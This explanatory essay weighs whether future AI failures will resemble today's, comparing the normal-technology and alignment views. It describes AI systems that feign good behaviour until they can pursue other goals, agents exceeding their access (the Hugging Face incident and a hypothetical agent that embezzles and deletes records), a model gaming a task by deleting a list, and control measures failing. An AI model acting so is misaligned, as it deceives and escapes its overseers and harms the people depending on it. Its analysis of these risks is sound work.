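# Will future AI failures resemble today's? The continuity and discontinuity views

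## The disagreement and the people who hold each side

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether more capable systems will fail in the same ways as today's. The continuity view holds that they will, that harms will continue to come mainly from the people, firms and institutions that build and use AI, and that familiar remedies such as testing, regulation and computer security will keep those harms manageable. The discontinuity view holds that some failures will be new. On this view, AI systems that can act on their own for long periods may go wrong in ways that today's incidents do not show, for instance by behaving well until they can succeed at pursuing a different goal, and such a failure might be impossible to reverse.

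Two texts published in April 2025 shaped the current argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a company builds AI systems that outdo humans at every task but cannot check what goals those systems have learned. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) traced the most urgent disputes over AI policy to this one disagreement.

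Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view. The opposing view has no agreed name. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the superintelligence view, but "alignment view" is more neutral and names the problem that most worries its holders.

### Agents, alignment and two kinds of failure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with little human intervention. A system that opens an airline's website, picks a flight to Paris, fills in the form and pays for it is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists the flights is not. AI 2027 introduces agents with similar examples, such as ordering a burrito through a delivery app or opening a budget spreadsheet and adding up the month's spending.

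Alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. The problem arises because developers train a very large neural network on text, then on instructions and ratings, and then look at how it behaves, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. If they want an honest assistant but the raters cannot tell a real citation from an invented one, the raters may score the invented one just as highly, and the training then rewards dishonesty.

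Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned user involved. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) published a simple case in which a model had to prevent sorting errors in a list. Its solution was to delete the entire list, since an empty list contains no errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a user intends harm, and from accidents, where the system does not work as designed. In their account, a misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command is faulty because people find it hard to specify completely what they want. AI 2027 warns of a second fault, which makes up much of what the alignment side fears. A company can carefully write down its wishes and train a model on the document, yet have no way to check that the model has adopted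 them. Narayanan and Kapoor do discuss a case of this, a system that appears aligned until it has enough power to do harm, but they treat it as an engineering problem.

A sociotechnical failure is a harm that a technical system and the people, incentives and organisations around it produce together. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it drew on a judgement that doctors had already made. Using that input was a technical mistake, but it endangered patients only because the tests did not expose it and hospitals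 put the tool into use.

Misalignment and sociotechnical failure overlap. If an operator gives an agent far more access than its task requires, and the agent uses it for something nobody asked for, the event is both. Much of the dispute is over whether the remedy should address the agent's misalignment or the sociotechnical failure.

### The failures on record

Nobody has a full count of AI failures. The public AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor caution that it therefore reflects the biases of what becomes news. Even so, the kinds of failure are clear enough. One is wrong predictions, such as the sepsis tool's. Another is biased decisions. Courts, insurers and child-protection agencies use statistical predictions to make choices about individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor list entrenched bias and discrimination among the large-scale risks of AI.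 A third is false or disturbing text. New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law, and "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in conversations longer than its developers had planned for. A fourth is misuse, in which people use AI to deceive or attack others, for example by writing phishing emails to steal passwords. Researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that election manipulation, which many observers had thought imminent, had not materialised. The last kind is agents exceeding their instructions. The best-known case is the July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, some commentators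 saw an outbreak of machine autonomy and others an ordinary security failure with poor isolation and excessive privileges.

### The normal-technology view

Narayanan is a professor and Kapoor, as of May 2026, a doctoral candidate. They had earlier written a newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, about AI's present and near-term effects. In September 2025 they renamed it after the essay, which they are expanding into a book for publication in 2027.

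Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool and a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, both of which they count as "normal" despite their large effects on the world. They predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to unfold, because products, workplaces and laws change slowly, and that people and organisations will stay in control throughout. They argue that people should keep that control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and they exclude military AI.

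Some readers have wrongly taken "normal" to mean "harmless". Narayanan and Kapoor expect job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance, damage to the free press and the concentration of power, and they consider these more important than the catastrophes that concern the other side. In the 2025 guide they added that powerful technologies have unpredictable social effects, because those effects arise from the interplay of technology and people. Their example was the harm that some people have suffered from sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear. That harm surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a catastrophe is possible, but they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they examine, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

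### The alignment view

Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI and called for more transparency from the leading AI companies when he left. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean specialises in forecasting AI chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

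AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation of agents helps to build a more capable one. The company cannot set its models' goals directly, so it can only train them, observe them and guess what their goals are. By April 2027 in the scenario, its safety team has a model that behaves well in nearly all the tests. The team cannot tell whether training worked, whether the model will act differently when circumstances change, or whether it is working against the company and biding its time. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows down.

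The year in the title of AI 2027 has caused much confusion. At publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later. They also thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be evidence against the scenario's timetable, but much weaker evidence against the claim that nobody can check what a capable model has learned.

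Some supporters of that claim never shared the timetable. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to turn out safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (September 2026) reported that he now saw a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Others have answered Narayanan and Kapoor directly. Alexander wrote a reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", and *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers similar ground with another year of evidence.

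### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, after the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought the two groups together and written a first draft. They all accept that alignment is unsolved, that present training will keep producing misaligned systems, often in ways that tests do not detect, and that nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence. They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres.

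Both sides also agree that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", which they define as AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if anyone develops and deploys such systems within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think AI could reach that level only through long practice in the real world, which limits the pace of progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI will more likely than not be developed and deployed within the decade.

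The two sides also disagree about how long safeguards outside the model, such as limited permissions and monitoring, will hold. Both want these measures, known as AI control, in place now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep managing the effects of AI as it advances. The AI 2027 team expects them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, and therefore considers alignment itself indispensable for strong AGI. This case for discontinuity concerns systems that do not yet exist, so today's failures alone cannot settle it.

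### What turns on the answer

If future failures will resemble present ones, it makes sense to strengthen society's general defences. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and limit the damage, whatever its source. It includes better computer security, duties to report failures, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and many organisations able to use AI defensively. Most of these measures help whichever view is right, and both groups support several of them.

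Releasing powerful models openly spreads defensive tools and prevents a handful of companies from holding all the power, which is good policy if the main danger is people using AI for their own ends. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, open release makes that system impossible to recall. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely watched companies might contain such a system, but it would concentrate power and create single points of failure if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work on measures like these, because a defence against one set of risks can make the other set worse.

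In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described the extraordinary government interventions they oppose in their renamed newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They do not rule such measures out, but they ask for a stronger justification as these features accumulate. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective action later.

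People on the alignment side think that preparation must begin before harm is demonstrated, because the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", followed in August by a set of proposals for pacing AI development in the United States. Kokotajlo discussed the plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary, much of the conversation was about how the United States and China could agree to slow down. Kokotajlo presents the plan as a proposal, not a forecast. On 30 September he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate.

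Some policy frameworks already address loss of control, although the two sides still disagree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, give California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as examples.

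## Six things that could stay the same or change

The word "continuity" covers at least six separate claims, and people in the two camps often argue about different ones. For example, one person may say that AI is improving smoothly, and another may reply that a capable system might deceive its makers. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the pace of progress and the second is about how AI could fail. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a similar point by proposing five separate tests of whether AI is following the usual course of a new technology. AI could pass the test of whether simple trends still predict how well systems perform, but fail the test of whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm.

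### What each sense means

The pace of capability gains is continuous if each generation of systems improves on the last by about as much as earlier trends would predict. Continuous progress can be very fast, since the trend itself may be steepening. Pace here refers to gains in what AI systems can do, not how quickly firms adopt them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods could improve suddenly but would still expect the economic effects to be gradual.

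A failure's mechanism is the chain of causes that leads from a system's design and use to the harm. Whether a mechanism counts as new depends on how specific the description is. "The system did something its developers did not intend" fits almost every failure, so under that description almost no failure would count as new. A stricter rule is that two failures share a mechanism if the same change to the system or its testing would have prevented both.

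The source of the harmful aim is the person, organisation or system whose goal leads to the harm. It might be a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails, or a company that saves money by cutting safety checks. Many failures have no harmful aim behind them. Future failures would differ from today's in this respect if an AI system learned a goal that nobody gave it and pursued that goal against the wishes of the people in charge. The system could do this without being conscious, as long as it kept steering towards the same outcome when people put obstacles in its way.

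Scale and reversibility concern how many people a failure harms and whether society can recover and correct the mistake. If a faulty tool kills a hospital patient, the death is irreversible, but the hospital can still withdraw the tool. Continuity here means harms stay within the range societies have recovered from before. The extreme case is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive.

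Small failures are a warning of large ones if they come first and have the same mechanism. A chatbot's invented citation is no warning about an agent that conceals its goals, because a fix for invented citations would not stop the concealment. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis is about this sense of continuity. They hypothesise that dangerous behaviour becomes apparent while systems are still far from causing serious harm.

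Existing remedies still work if the kinds of measures that contained earlier technologies, such as testing, liability, regulation and computer security, would keep the harm within bounds when people apply them properly. So if a firm skips a precaution and an accident follows, that is not evidence that the precaution would have failed.

### Smooth progress and new failures

In the joint Asterisk article, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, describe AI progress as continuous, with a dramatic acceleration once AI systems fully automate AI research. They do not expect a sharp boundary between normal and abnormal AI, since they think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives. But they expect safeguards that work on weaker systems to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

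These expectations are compatible because a steady increase can cross a threshold. A lock-picker who gets slightly better every week may fail to open a particular door for months and then succeed. If safeguards against AI systems fail in the same way, steadily rising test scores are no evidence that the safeguards will hold. Likewise, a sudden jump in scores would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. Faster progress still matters indirectly, because it leaves institutions less time to adapt.

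Gradual and sudden failure could also be part of the same course of events, as Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019). He described two problems, one gradual and one sudden, and expected them to interact. He doubted the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

One is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. Machine learning lets institutions try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measure, so they may get better at hitting their targets while achieving less of what the targets were meant to measure. In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", companies raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors hold valuable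 shares while their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. For a while people notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct, and there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The other problem is that training might produce systems that seek influence. Developers adjust a system repeatedly and keep the versions that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Favouring systems that seem honest does not help much, since seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Then they would stop cooperating, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.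 This is a version of the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while weak or watched and acts on different goals once it can succeed. Christiano calls it "going out with a bang". He thinks it would differ from an ordinary disaster mainly in its aftermath, when people would be left with powerful systems they could not remove.

The slow failure is better supported than the influence-seeking one because institutions already chase poor measures. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He sees some hope because training changes systems gradually, and it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. He expects some automated systems to fail badly from time to time, but if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see the medium-sized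 one that would persuade them to put effort into a general solution.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes a single abrupt, large-scale event that reaches every part of society and meets nothing to slow it down. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose sole goal is to make paperclips, which takes over resources and stops people from switching it off because both help it make more. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions, each affecting particular sectors, make one another worse over time and weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

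Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading programs have made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that can no longer cooperate drift into wars. Most of these harms are familiar, and none would end civilisation by itself.

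One objection to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor say their priorities roughly match her distinction, with two differences. Her account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary course of capitalism. They also think such harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

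Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without an attacker or a trigger. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would depend less on people. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to answer to their citizens. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that did not.

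Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so they conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, and focuses its remedies on how society integrates AI and meets people's basic needs.

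Much depends on whether AI can replace people almost everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues think it may, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI could do both. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that machines do not yet do, with a growing share of jobs consisting of specifying and supervising the work of AI systems. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms and governments will still need people, and the main premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is false.

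Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. In both, Jedlička says, every feedback loop makes matters worse and none slows the process. Yet new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere in the same way. Jedlička expects conflict and diverging paths, possibly including a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, before anyone has built it. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail.

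This criticism weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than the claim about incentives. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose their positions and that AI-run security forces could suppress protest. Christiano expects that some states may restrain AI and then fall behind economically and militarily. The central disagreement is whether a society can restrain AI without greater losses than it will accept.

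### Where each position stands

| Position | Pace of capability gains | Mechanism of failure | Source of the harmful aim | Scale and reversibility | Small failures first? | Existing remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-technology view (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Jumps in methods possible; gradual effects | Familiar | People and organisations | Serious, unlikely to be existential | Yes | Work if people strengthen them |
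| Alignment view (AI 2027 authors, Asterisk) | Continuous, then much faster | New: systems defeat outside controls | AI systems | Possibly irreversible | Tests often miss them | Fail as AI becomes superhuman |
| Christiano, slow failure | No jump needed | Familiar, but far stronger | Institutions chasing poor measures | Gradual, permanent loss of influence | Yes, but no clear alarm | Work for a while |
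| Christiano, sudden failure | No jump needed | New: influence-seeking systems | AI systems | Sudden and unrecoverable | Small ones yes, medium ones perhaps not | Fail once systems outthink them |
| Kasirzadeh, decisive route | Superintelligence arrives | New: one system overrides all checks | AI system | Abrupt and unrecoverable | No build-up needed | Need strict central control |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative route | No jump needed | Familiar harms that interact | Largely people | Gradual, then unrecoverable collapse | Yes, many | Need joint monitoring across sectors |
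| Kulveit and colleagues | Incremental | Institutions stop needing people | Ordinary incentives | Gradual, effectively irreversible | Yes, but prosperity may hide them | Not enough |
| Jedlička | Differs between countries | Social conflict over AI | Rival groups of people | Open | Protests now, upheavals hard to foresee | Resistance may change the course |

Four of the positions in the table combine gradual progress with an irreversible outcome, so smooth progress alone is not reassuring. The table also separates two reasons for pessimism that call for different work. Better alignment methods would help against the influence-seeking systems that Christiano fears, but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed them.

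### Three cases

Epic's sepsis tool did well in tests because it drew on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Its failure was of an old kind in nearly every sense. It involved no leap in capability, and neither the company nor the software aimed to hurt patients. Individual patients may have suffered permanent harm, but hospitals could see the missed cases and stop using the tool. A trial in working hospitals before general use, a standard precaution in medicine, would have exposed the problem. Remedies are the one complication. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs, and that auditing methods are not yet good enough. They see this as a major reason why most software that predicts people's behaviour for important decisions still uses simple, decades-old statistics.

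In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, may have played a part. Market panics are old, but when programs drive prices down faster than people can react, the mechanism is different, because calming human traders would not stop the fall. The aims were old, since the programs' owners wanted ordinary profits and nobody needed to want a crash. The losses were large but mostly reversible. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Adding rules after an accident is an old practice, and it worked here because the market survived. Whether remedies work can therefore depend on whether the harm is reversible.

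Suppose an agent handles a company's purchasing. It passes every test, works faultlessly for a year and earns the authority to make large payments. Then it starts sending money to an account nobody approved and deletes the records. The company has given it more power, but its abilities need not have changed, so nothing new has happened in the sense of pace.

Whether the mechanism is new depends on why the tests missed the behaviour. The agent may have responded badly to an unusual combination of invoices that never came up in testing. That would resemble the sepsis tool's failure, and more realistic tests could have prevented it. Or the agent may have recognised the tests and behaved well because it was being tested. In that case, the harmful aim would be the agent's own, its good record would have given no warning, and more tests of the same kind might not help. Even then, weaker agents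 might have tried something similar earlier, clumsily enough for people to notice.

Even then, the scale and the remedies would remain open questions. A company can recover from one theft, but a country might not recover if copies of the same agent ran its banks and power grid and all acted together. Businesses have long used spending limits, second signatures and independent audits to guard against employees who wait to be trusted before they steal. These controls would work on the agent until it could get round them, which AI 2027 predicts it eventually will. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can examine a machine's internal workings, an advantage they lack with a dishonest employee. They add that the value of this advantage depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

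## The argument that future failures will resemble today's

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for continuity by arguing that many steps separate a gain in what AI can do from any effect on society, which gives people many chances to intervene.

Their argument about safety rests on five premises:

1. Losing control of AI depends on how much power AI systems have, and people decide how much power to give them.
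2. Organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are costly, and do so only after it has proved reliable on lesser tasks. A system that takes instructions too literally will therefore fail early.
3. Firms pay for the accidents their AI systems cause, or governments can make them pay.
4. Safety engineering and defences outside the model limit harm, whatever caused it.
5. An agent that pursues a single, badly specified objective will be ineffective before it is dangerous.

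The premises work like a series of barriers, several of which a catastrophe would have to get past, so the argument can survive one weak premise. It is weakened more if one pressure, such as a race to release products, undermines several premises at once. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies to most of these claims on behalf of the AI 2027 team.

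### 1. People decide how much power AI has

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that intelligence is poorly defined and can't be placed on a single scale, and that power matters more for judging the danger.

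Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared route to disaster into two steps. First, more capable AI systems acquire more power, and then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They think the alignment side has little hope of preventing the first step and so tries to make powerful systems safe. They would rather keep AI systems from acquiring that power. For example, a program that reads X-rays better than any radiologist is not much of a threat if all it can do is write a report.

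Alexander thinks arguing over the word "intelligence" obscures the issue. A jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, though it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is. Likewise, an AI system could be so much more capable than people that the definition of intelligence no longer matters. He expects AI companies to use such a system to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

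Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving itself. For example, a drug trial still has to be finished and a law still has to be changed, however good the algorithm is. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

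Their reply works well against self-improvement alone. It is less convincing against a system that can persuade or deceive the people who maintain the limits, so it depends on their separate prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuasion. Agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that known control methods would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident shows that people can fail to withhold power even when they are able to, which is less serious than being unable to withhold it.

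### 2. Adoption is slow and follows proven reliability

In reply to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation would not let a system make consequential decisions until it had done well in less important work, and that a system without common sense would fail at that stage. They give the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would promptly shut it down and redesign it.

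They have two historical reasons for expecting adoption to be slow. First, organisations must change before they can benefit from a new technology. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Second, AI systems improve slowly through real-world practice when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because engineers could not safely put vastly more cars on the road after each improvement.

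Alexander's counterexample to the paperclip errand is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 the company released an update that told Grok to avoid political correctness. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company took it offline only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Alexander concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the least cautious ones determine how quickly AI is adopted.

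Each side also cites figures on how widely people use AI:

| Group | Finding | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
| Doctors, 2024 | About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor |
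| Legal professionals | Use rose from 19% to 79% in one year | AI Futures Project |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help write code | AI Futures Project |
| US government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |
| ChatGPT users | Fewer than 1% used "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which can make a product available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, how much and for what. When a survey finds that most doctors use AI, many of them may only be transcribing dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking AI for a second opinion a more serious use, but a sensible one, because even an unreliable tool can help a doctor spot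 a mistake.

Alexander doubts that hours of use are the right measure. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. Reporters suspected that US officials had done this for the tariffs announced in April 2025, but the government denies it. Even if the reporters were wrong, diffusion figures can show that AI has not yet transformed work without ruling out that someone has relied on it for an important decision.

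The evidence from 2026 has the same limitation. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Derek Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reported that Thompson agreed the American economy still looked normal, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. This supports their prediction of gradual economic effects, but employment figures don't record failures such as a doctor trusting a wrong answer. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the LessWrong post, grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but treats this as the wrong question.

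Whether firms wait for proven reliability is a separate question from whether they adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that AI agents can do many tasks that they cannot do dependably. They call this the capability-reliability gap, and *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser that tries to quantify it. The gap gives careful firms a reason to wait, and firms that do not wait are using agents that may fail.

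This premise is strongest for ordinary businesses with something to lose. The filter does not apply to attackers or AI companies. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, so their case about misuse depends on defences instead. AI companies run new models before any customer has adopted them. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI happened during testing, a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor now say they paid too little attention to.

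### 3. Firms bear the cost of accidents, or can be made to

Competition between firms has often made products and workplaces less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Firms could cut corners because customers and workers found it hard to judge safety and suffered much of the harm when something went wrong. Inspections, safety standards, labelling and liability made firms bear more of the cost of that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race to cut corners ends once this happens.

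The argument's main modern example is self-driving cars. As of April 2025, Waymo, known for its caution, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise had expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was due to shut down that year. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had been forced to sell it. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing its cars on its customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

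Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Waymo succeeded and the others struggled partly because of safety. Their best evidence is Cruise, which fell behind partly because it lost its licence. Four companies are a small sample, though, and Tesla's case was still unresolved. Car crashes are also unusually easy to trace, because each happens at a known time and place and involves an identifiable vehicle, and they immediately damage the manufacturer's reputation.

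Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Platforms use AI to recommend content, and critics blame these systems for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors towards more recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this turned out differently from transport because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and because society has had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport. They expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. Harm is easier to trace when an agent wipes a company's files than when a chatbot gradually feeds someone's delusions.

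The threat of bankruptcy deters careless firms, but no penalty helps after an accident so large that nobody can recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a dominant company could "take down civilization with it", and they see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming so dominant.

The AI Futures Project team also point out that Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI. The US Defense Department buys AI from the same companies that serve the public, and in 2025 it signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that depends on these companies for its defence may be reluctant to restrain them.

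In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor called on policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That is a sensible remedy, but it shows that much of this premise is a recommendation, because governments can make firms pay for harm but have not yet fully done so for AI agents.

### 4. Safety engineering and downstream defences

Narayanan and Kapoor see a limited role for both trusting the model and having a person approve everything it does, though people often discuss AI control as a choice between the two. They argue that when a person must approve every action, usually either that person ends up approving without thinking or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor.

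They favour the many methods in between, most of which come from other kinds of engineering. A monitor can alert someone when a system departs from its expected behaviour. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. The principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires, so an agent that books meeting rooms cannot read the payroll. Designers can also make actions reversible. Newer ideas include having simple, reliable AI systems supervise more capable ones that may be less reliable.

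Other defences are "downstream" of the model: they protect the places where harm would occur. A model cannot distinguish a request for a persuasive email that will be used to sell shoes from one that will be used to steal a password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect downstream defences to help against misaligned AI too, because a well-protected power grid is harder for either a person or an AI to attack.

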